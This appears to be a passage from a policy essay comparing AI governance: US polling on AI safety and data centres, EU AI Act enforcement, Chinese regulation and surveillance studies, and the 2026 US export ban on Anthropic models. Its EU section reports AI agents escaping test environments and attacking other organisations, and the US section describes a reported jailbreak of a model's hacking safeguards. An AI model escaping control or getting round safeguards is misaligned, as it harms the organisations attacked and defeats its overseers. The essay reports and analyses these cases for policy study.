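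Most respondents favoured caution over speed under several wordings of the question. In May 2025, 77 per cent told the Axios Harris poll that companies should get AI right even if progress was slower (The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*). In December, eight in ten of 1,001 registered voters chose a careful approach over advancing rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*). By early October 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll had found that 86 per cent wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, according to the Arabic-language El Balad's *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*.

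These questions seem to test, though only weakly, whether people would give something up for safety. Someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast won't see slower development as a sacrifice. A harder question would name something the respondent might lose, such as an earlier treatment for a disease. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind.

The University of Maryland (2025) came closer to a proper test by asking people about the argument that regulation harms innovation. Majorities in both parties were receptive to it, but they still favoured all five regulatory proposals in the survey, which Congress was then considering. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June. When they had to choose between policies, mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative.

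### How many people want a pause?

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. The 63 per cent figure looks hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's poll, in which only 30 per cent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until its safety could be assessed.

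But Quinnipiac's respondents could also choose to slow development down, and 47 per cent did. Another 14 per cent wanted to keep the present pace and 5 per cent wanted to speed up. So 77 per cent wanted a pause or a slowdown. If the Journal's poll did not offer a slowdown, many respondents who would have preferred one may have chosen a pause. The Journal's figure, as Austin describes it, also covers data centres, which many people dislike for other reasons. Third Way, a centrist American think tank, similarly concluded from its poll that voters would give up some speed for safety but were not ready to freeze innovation entirely.

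Most Americans therefore seem to want AI to slow down, but the evidence that most want it to stop is weaker.

### Data centres and the electricity bill

Data centres are the part of AI that people can most easily picture, and most Americans oppose having one nearby. In March 2026, 65 per cent opposed one in their community, according to a Quinnipiac poll reported in Tech and Business' *55% of Americans Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*. In August, 61 per cent opposed new ones in their area, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

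Opposition in Annenberg's polls rose by 12 points between February and March and August, which implies that it started at about 49 per cent. Quinnipiac's figure was 65 per cent at almost the same time. A gap of 16 points is too large to blame on chance, so the two pollsters probably worded the question or offered the answers differently. Comparing Quinnipiac's March figure with Annenberg's August figure would therefore be misleading, because it would suggest that opposition fell a little. It is much safer to measure a trend using polls from the same pollster.

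In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres anywhere in the country, and even more opposed building them in their own area (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* reports that nearly a third of people who supported a local data centre would no longer want it if it raised their household costs by $5 a month, and only a third would still want it at $50. Much of this support was not very firm, given how small a cost $5 a month is. Support for AI safety rules might shrink in the same way if a pollster put a monthly price on them, though the rules may have more committed supporters.

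Poll results also depend on the policies offered. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* (2026) reports a June 2026 Morning Consult poll that asked Americans to choose between two responses to rising electricity demand. In that poll, 45 per cent chose to stop building data centres and 38 per cent chose to build more of them along with more electricity supply. In December 2025 Navigator Research, an American polling project, tested two replies to an argument in favour of data centres. A call to build them while protecting consumers and the environment came out 44 points ahead, but a call to slow or stop their "rampant construction" came out only 4 points ahead.

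### Companies, Congress or the states

When pollsters ask directly who should be in charge of AI, the answers seem to contradict each other. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a survey of 1,002 registered voters conducted from 15 to 18 May 2026. The table lists its results alongside earlier ones.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
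| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should write the rules? (several answers allowed) | US government 54%; companies together 53%; each company for itself 16% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Who should test systems before release? (several answers allowed) | Independent experts 72%; government 48%; each company 37% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI? (one answer) | Tech industry 28%; state governments 26%; Congress 24%; president 11%; nobody about 10% |
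| Fox News, May 2026 | Who should have a great deal of responsibility? (each rated separately) | Tech industry 54%; federal government 51%; state governments 39% |

In December, the three government options together got 61 per cent, but the technology industry came first because support for government was split among them. When respondents could rate each body separately in May, about half said the industry should have a great deal of responsibility, and about half said the same of the federal government.

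"Responsibility" is also ambiguous. Some voters may have meant that companies should make the decisions, and others that companies should be held accountable for the damage. The second reading fits better with how little people trust the companies. In Pew's February survey, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in the people who lead AI companies.

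Poll results also conflict on federal versus state control. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, reports that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one, and that 81 per cent of likely voters thought Congress should let states make their own laws to protect children online. Yet in Fox's May poll, more voters assigned a great deal of responsibility to the federal government than to the states.

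Public Citizen has a stake in the answer, so its survey deserves some caution, but the findings may be compatible. A person can think the federal government should regulate AI, doubt that it will, and want her state to be able to act in the meantime.

### Trust follows whoever is in office

The share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose only slightly between 2024 and 2026, from 62 to 67 per cent. Gottfried and colleagues show that Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Over that period, in which a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, the share rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats and fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans.

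When people say whether they trust "the government" with AI, many are partly giving their opinion of the president. This makes it harder to use such polls to design a regulator, which should outlast several presidents. It also suggests that a regulator too closely tied to one president would lose the trust of about half the country whenever the presidency changed party.

Neither party has much of an advantage on AI at present. In AP-NORC's September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither. The gap between the parties is well within the margin of error. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

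### Scientists and other experts

Independent experts got the strongest support of any body in Gallup's questions, but only for testing systems. The published results for the question about who should write the rules do not mention them. Many people may want experts to measure the danger and somebody else to decide how to respond, which is close to Dahl's distinction between delegating a task and handing over power. The word "independent" probably also raised support, since most people would prefer experts who are independent.

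Trust in scientists is also somewhat partisan. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults from 7 to 16 October 2025 and found that Democrats and Republicans differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind, although AI itself was not a polarised issue.

In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Respondents had high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in armed forces, Chinese technology companies and Facebook. The survey is old for such a fast-moving field and was done before any developer had released a popular chatbot. The respondents' trust in scientific organisations is also unsurprising,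 since they are scientists themselves.

### Views from 25 countries

The best international evidence comes from Pew, which asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, as well as a separate American sample. The "trust" figures combine "a lot of" and "some" trust, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

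| Who would regulate AI | Median share who trust it | Median share who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents' own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

These medians count every country equally, so India has no more weight than Greece. The figures for the three large powers come from Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), and the figure for people's own countries comes from *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). People's trust in their own country varied widely. It was 89 per cent in India, 74 per cent in Indonesia and 72 per cent in Israel, but 22 per cent in Greece, as IT-Online reported.

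These levels of confidence, four times as high in India as in Greece, do not measure how competent each country's regulators are. Within the European Union, confidence in the EU itself was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in Greece and Italy, although the same EU law on AI applies in all four. The difference must come mostly from something else, such as how people feel about the EU or about governments in general.

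Still, the low figures for the United States and China matter because the leading developers are there. In the typical country Pew surveyed, a project under American control, like the one Forethought proposed, would start with the trust of only a minority of the public.

Americans are divided over sharing control. In Fox's May poll, 51 per cent wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49 per cent wanted to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination and six in ten Republicans opposed it. Gallup had found more support for working together when it asked about developing the technology. In that survey, 42 per cent preferred to work with a broad coalition of allies, 19 per cent with a few close allies, and 14 per cent alone. The wording may have contributed to the difference, because "allies" sounds friendlier than "other countries", which include China. Neither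 question was about letting an international body overrule the American government, which could have much less support.

### What a majority can decide

Public support for a regulator is weak evidence that its inspectors could do their job, such as noticing that a model was hiding a dangerous ability. Many respondents also know little about AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, described knowledge and experience of AI as "broad, but not deep". In March 2026, 27 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they had never used an AI tool.

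In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33 per cent saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction. That share is poor evidence of the actual risk, because most respondents have heard the same few warnings and so are not the independent judges that Condorcet's theorem requires. The public has a much better claim to say how much risk it would accept in return for faster progress, since that depends on what people value. Polls on this second question are unusually consistent.

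Surveys are much less helpful about which institutions should control AI. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government. A company's engineers, a federal agency and a president who ignores both could all claim to meet that demand. A law requiring independent tests would probably be popular, but someone would have to appoint the testers and decide what happens after a bad result. The largest group of Americans trusts neither party to handle AI.

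## Comparing states: expert regulation in the European Union and party control in China

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives the AI Office the job of examining powerful AI models and sets out what can follow a bad result. The office is a department of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In China, agencies that answer to the Communist Party decide which AI services the public may use, and voters cannot remove the Party. Control in the EU is mostly technocratic, under politicians whom voters can indirectly remove, while control in China is authoritarian. Officials in both places used their powers over AI in 2026.

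### A model's path through the AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats a large language model as a general-purpose model because it can do many kinds of task. A company that trains one and wants to sell it in Europe must document it for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

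Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is under the threshold, but twice as much text would put it over.

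The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission can receive notice before training ends. The company may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the category. This power is sensible because the amount of computing is a better measure of a model's cost than of its danger.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has to test it, reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code and Meta did not (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), though Meta still has to obey the law.

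Much of the evidence about compliance comes from the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which several campaign groups and researchers asked the EU to build its own capacity to check what developers report about their computing and test results.

### What the AI Office can do

According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the AI Office was due to gain 38 staff for this work and can interview a company's employees. A Scientific Panel of independent experts supports the office, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives the panel's size as 60. The panel can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides how to respond.

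The Commission usually begins by asking for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then order the company to reduce a risk, or restrict the model or remove it from the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with annual sales of €30 billion, a 3 per cent fine is €900 million, or about eleven days' sales. A developer that expected to gain more than that by skipping a test might risk the fine, particularly if it thought nobody would notice. Exclusion from the European market would be a bigger threat, but the Commission may hesitate to use it because European customers would lose the product.

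### The first months of enforcement

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

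On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but she said the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

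So the regulator had the authority to act but struggled to detect incidents. A reporting duty cannot help if neither the developer nor the regulator knows about an incident, and a journalist or the victim has to find it.

The incidents also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models still in testing, since some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official told reporters the rules would not apply during tests, but would apply if a model got out and affected the EU market. If the courts accept this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but would have less power over the careless test that allowed it. In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the matter offer a stronger argument, that an escape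 could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

According to the same unnamed people, the Commission was planning in December to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that had urged early use of the powers, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The tone so far is cautious, but that may be right, because a hasty case based on a disputed reading of the law could fail in court.

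### The duties that the EU postponed

The Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets welfare benefits. Most of these rules were due to take effect in August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

There was a practical case for the delay, because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late. Public bodies were not ready either. Uuk notes that the template for the required assessment of a system's effects on fundamental rights was still a draft in November 2026. But people denied a job or benefit by a biased system will wait sixteen months longer for protection, and they had little influence over the timetable.

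The same package, the Omnibus, tightened other rules by banning AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December. In January 2026 the Commission had begun investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot.

### Who can hold the Commission to account

A company that the Commission fines can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or change the fine. The European Parliament can question commissioners, and it can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds majority of the votes cast. It has never done so, though the Commission resigned in 1999 when dismissal looked likely.

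If the AI Office does too little, the public has weaker remedies than a developer has against a harsh decision. Anyone can send a complaint, and employees can report their company confidentially. The European Ombudsman can investigate poor administration but cannot give binding orders. A citizen who sues usually has to show that the Commission's conduct affects her directly and individually, which is difficult when the danger affects everyone.

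The Commission has aims besides safety. It wants Europe to catch up in AI, and its AI Office both promotes innovation and enforces the rules. The US Atomic Energy Commission faced a more severe version of this conflict. The European Commission also handles trade with the United States. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. An independent agency might find such pressure easier to ignore, but Parliament would find it harder to remove that agency's head.

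### A service's path through Chinese regulation

Suppose a company in Hangzhou wants to launch a chatbot. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also an office of the Communist Party. Under rules from 2023, a service that could influence public opinion has to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm. The company applies through the provincial branch, and the national office makes the final decision.

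A technical standard from 2024 sets out what an assessment involves. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a list of permitted ones. The permitted list includes questions about China's political system, so a company cannot pass simply by making its model avoid politics.

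China's 2023 rules do not cover research models that a company keeps from the public. Chinese regulation is therefore strict at release and much weaker during training, as in the EU.

On 10 April 2026 the Chinese government added rules for AI that imitates a human companion, and they took effect on 15 July, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, but not ordinary customer service or study aids. A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when it launches such a service, or when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users, according to Hunton's *China’s First Regulatory Framework for Virtual Companions Soon to Take Effect*. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent.

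Many of these rules would be popular in a democracy. Providers must send a reminder to people who have been chatting for more than two hours, respond when someone seems suicidal, and avoid encouraging dependence. But according to the state newspaper *Economic Information Daily*, the same rules forbid content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system. The rules therefore give lonely teenagers some protection from manipulation while also preventing their AI companions from discussing replacing the government.

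### What Beijing can stop and what outsiders can check

The Chinese government can stop a consumer service quickly. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, the chatbots of ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, suspended their AI agent features around the time the companion rules took effect. The companies may have found compliance too costly or too uncertain. Officials can also act without a new rule. In November 2020 they halted the record share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had just criticised financial regulators in public.

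Beijing has less power over models whose weights Chinese companies have published, because copies are already on computers abroad. It also leaves much of the daily work to companies, which design their own reviews and have to detect distress in private conversations, and to provincial offices, which receive the assessments. A company may not share those conversations without consent unless the law requires it, and users cannot easily monitor how that exception is used.

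The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of services that complete the filing process, about 300 by the end of 2024. It does not publish their assessments or the names of services it rejected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the process catches dangerous systems or mainly political speech. Most reports of compliance come from state media or the companies themselves.

### Police purchases and protest

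The most careful evidence on how the Chinese state uses AI concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether protests lead local police to buy the technology, whether the technology then reduces protest, and whether its suppliers become more innovative. The study matches 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records and the software releases of 7,837 companies.

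Beraja and colleagues followed each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, over time and accounted for changes in its economy, since growth alone might explain why police buy more AI in restless places. A large rise in unrest, of about 18 events in a quarter, was followed by roughly 0.7 extra police AI contracts in the next quarter, compared with an average of 1.7.

They also used the weather as a natural experiment. When people protest elsewhere in China, local weather affects whether people in a given area protest too, but weather by itself gives the police no obvious reason to buy facial recognition. Purchases rose even more after unrest that the weather had helped produce, so the unrest was probably the cause.

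The researchers tested whether the technology worked by looking at days when the weather favoured protest. In prefectures whose police had bought considerably more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by about half. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing and not just from having a modern local government.

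This second result is less certain than the first. In two of the four versions of the analysis, the reduction of a quarter narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. Also, unlike the weather, the amount of AI the police owned was a matter of choice, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in other ways.

Within two years of a first police contract from an area with unrest, a supplier produced about ten more software products than would otherwise be expected, an increase of 49 per cent. These included commercial products, and the supplier was also about three times as likely to begin exporting. However, the number of releases is weak evidence of their quality, and the whole data set contains only 176 export deals.

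The findings of Beraja and colleagues suggest that authoritarian rulers do not always have to choose between control and new technology. China's rulers seem to have gained some of both, while their citizens became less able to challenge them. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its innovation. Their data also end before chatbots became popular.

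Preventing protests may harm the rulers themselves. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that Beijing tolerates news of local unrest because it reveals what local officials are hiding. If so, police who prevent protests also remove one of the few ways the central government learns of its mistakes.

### Six systems in six countries

Democracies use AI for policing too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems at ten stages, from the first idea to their current state. It draws on public documents, audits and investigative reports, most of them examined in July and August 2025.

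| System | Where | Main use | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Flagging possible welfare fraud | The city dismantled it after bias audits |
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates | Expanding |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Finding suspects in public places | Expanding |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommending military targets | Reportedly out of use, but unconfirmed |
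| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Flagging people, mainly Uyghurs, to police | Expanding |
| Sfera | Moscow | Metro payments and identifying passengers | Expanding |

In Amsterdam, a test showed that the program was more likely to wrongly flag applications from people who were not Dutch. The city had built the program itself and let outsiders evaluate it, so it had the evidence and the authority to stop the program. It did so without waiting for the AI Act's high-risk duties to take effect.

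Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, according to Sania and colleagues, police had used it to detain 141 residents for taking part in protests, and had arrested some past protesters ahead of public holidays. A 2022 Russian law exempts the police from its limits on biometric data.

Safeguards failed in democracies as well. American police must record why they search the number-plate database, but many entries are too vague to audit. The cameras belong to thousands of separate customers, including businesses and homeowners' associations, so no single body can shut the network down.

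The study is useful for showing how such systems escape oversight, but not for estimating how often they do. Sania and colleagues chose systems that could serve authoritarian ends and had English-language documents, and they left the study of features that might prevent abuse to later work. Four of the six systems belong to countries that the study classes as democracies. The account of how Amsterdam found the bias is better evidence for open testing than the count of one in six.

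### Speed, correction and the right to challenge

China regulates faster than the EU, though by less than it first appears. Its companion rules took effect less than seven months after a draft was published in December 2025. The AI Act took more than five years to go from a proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models, but it covers far more. The EU's ban on sexual deepfakes is a fairer comparison, and it took effect about ten months after the Grok investigation began. Both governments acted on released products, while the most worrying incidents of 2026 happened in tests, which matters for any proposal to give governments emergency powers over dangerous technologies.

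The difference is clearer when the authorities make a mistake. In the EU, a company can argue in court that the Commission has misread the law, and a newspaper can report an incident the Commission missed. People in China can also sue government agencies, but the courts work under the Party's leadership, and other founders probably learned from Ma's experience to complain in private. China's leaders can still correct mistakes, and can change a rule in weeks once they want to. But they are less likely to hear about an error that embarrasses them, or to be bothered by one that helps them stay in power.

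This comparison doesn't show whether expert regulation or party control works better. The EU and China also differ in wealth, legal tradition and industrial structure. Most of the developers that the AI Office questions are American, so European politicians can be strict without hurting many local employers, while the Chinese government is regulating companies it wants to outcompete foreign rivals. Any of these differences might explain a difference in results, and the results themselves are hard to observe. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became public partly because the companies disclosed them, and a similar escape at a Chinese developer might stay secret, as the smallpox outbreak on the Aral Sea did for three decades.

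Comparing places that share a government avoids some of these problems. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures under the same national laws and ruling party, so their study is stronger evidence on its narrow question than any comparison of the EU with China. But because the prefectures shared a political system, the study cannot show whether police who answered to an elected mayor would have bought the cameras.

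## Observed in the United States: the federal executive against AI developers

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's and no system of prior approval like China's. When its government moved against AI developers in 2026, the president and his appointees relied on laws that Congress had passed for other purposes, mainly to control exports and to keep saboteurs out of military supplies. Two disputes with Anthropic tested how far those laws go. In the first, officials forced two models offline because they thought them dangerous. In the second, they shut the company out of federal work after it refused to permit every lawful military use of its models.

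### A voluntary review

President Trump postponed an order on advanced AI in the spring, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). He signed a slimmer version on 2 June. Lobbyists had reportedly got the review period cut from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

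Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may help officials choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licences, and nobody can enforce it in court.

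The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out or the review is too short to find the risks. The tests used to decide which models qualify are also classified, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials have set the threshold sensibly.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The law firm HSF Kramer puts the deadline for compliance at 90 minutes. Anthropic could not separate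 Americans from foreigners that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

The evidence for the ban is disputed. Officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, traces the warning to an Amazon researcher and reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also builds competing models.

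Anthropic replied that the government had described the problem to it only verbally. It understood the technique to be asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. In a demonstration Anthropic reviewed, Fable had found a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also thought that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that developers could hardly release anything if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall.

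Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. He would not say whether Jassy had raised concerns. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman mentions two other explanations in circulation. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission, and the other is that the ban continued the quarrel over military use.

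Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play down the jailbreak. But the letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders could not compare the two accounts. The quick reversal doesn't show which account was right either, since the threat may have been small from the start or the company may have dealt with it.

### Who could contest the ban

The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications, but Kessler said a letter like this did not need their agreement.

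Export law fits AI services badly because it was written for things that cross borders. When a customer abroad uses Fable, the model's weights stay on a server and the customer receives only answers. The rules do treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so a Canadian engineer in Seattle might count as a customer abroad. But the export bureau itself has said that the mere possibility of access does not count as releasing a technology, according to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former adviser at the department, thought the letter was "so badly drafted" that it might not restrict chatbot access at all, according to Gizmodo.

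Anthropic was the obvious company to bring a lawsuit, but it negotiated instead. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may also get faster results by cooperating than by litigating. That may be good advice for a company, especially one that needs the same officials' goodwill for its next release, but if companies follow it, courts will rarely hear the arguments against such orders.

One customer, Legion, did sue. It is an American company that makes software for lawyers and has Canadian developers working in Canada. On 23 June it told a federal court that losing Fable had done it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It also argued that the ban went beyond what the export statute allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). That was probably its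 most promising argument, because Congress exempted export decisions from most of the ordinary rules on court review of agencies, so a challenger mostly has to show that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Lutnick lifted the ban a week after Legion sued, but a restriction this short can do most of its damage before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

Members of Congress could question Kessler only afterwards. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Another member asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Because officials can back the review with this threat, it is voluntary only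 in a fairly weak sense.

Officials also got results without sending a letter. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly because the government had asked it to. A customer would find a private request even harder to challenge, because there may be no order for a court to cancel.

### Presidential regulation

The June ban resembles a wider practice that Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), in *Presidential Regulation*, trace back to the early republic. They define presidential regulation as a president's use of his own constitutional or statutory powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not clearly plan. Presidents of both parties have done this. In his first term, Trump restricted the technologies that American telecommunications companies could buy. Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supplies, to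 regulate AI developers.

Presidents have good reasons to prefer this method. An agency making a rule usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments, but a president does not. Judges also defer more to presidents, especially on foreign affairs and national security, and a president can cut short the usual bargaining between departments. Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to grow because Congress is deadlocked and ambitious agency rules often fail in court. They think it makes regulation less transparent, accountable and stable.

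*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) applies this criticism to the June ban. The criticism doesn't fit exactly, because a department sent the letter under a statute, while Meyer and Sitaraman write about presidents' own actions. Still, the ban had most of the features they object to. Officials published no draft, skipped the review by other departments and reversed themselves within three weeks.

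Meyer and Sitaraman reject the defense that a president's decisions are democratic because he is the only official, apart from the vice-president, whom the whole country elects, according to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship. They argue that legislation requires compromise among representatives from all over the country, whereas a president regulating alone chooses which interest groups and experts to consult. The Fable case illustrates the problem, because if the reports are right, the head of Amazon could reach the White House with a warning, while a small company like Legion had to go to court.

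The better defence of executive action is that it is fast. If a model's safeguards fail, criminals could use it to attack banks or hospitals within days, while a new rule takes months and a new law often takes years. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, oppose the ban but accept that such a failure could give attackers a real advantage. The ban was also easy to reverse, which Collingridge would have counted in its favour.

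But the ban also took the models away from people who defend computer networks, along with everyone else. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign customers will turn to Chinese models whose weights they can download and keep. They note that the Chinese company Z.ai released one the day after the ban and advertised access without borders. No company can train such a model overnight, so the ban can at most have changed the timing and advertising of Z.ai's release. Still, the worry that foreign customers will lose trust in American models is plausible.

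Officials could act quickly without so much secrecy. For example, a law could let them suspend a model for two weeks if they gave the developer their evidence, and require a court to approve any extension. Anthropic says it would accept a government power to block unsafe releases under a clear statutory process. Other AI executives have asked for formal rules too, including some who had backed Trump's promise to leave the industry alone, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Predictable rules would benefit the companies' customers as well as the companies.

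### The Pentagon's ultimatum

The dispute with the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began earlier. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

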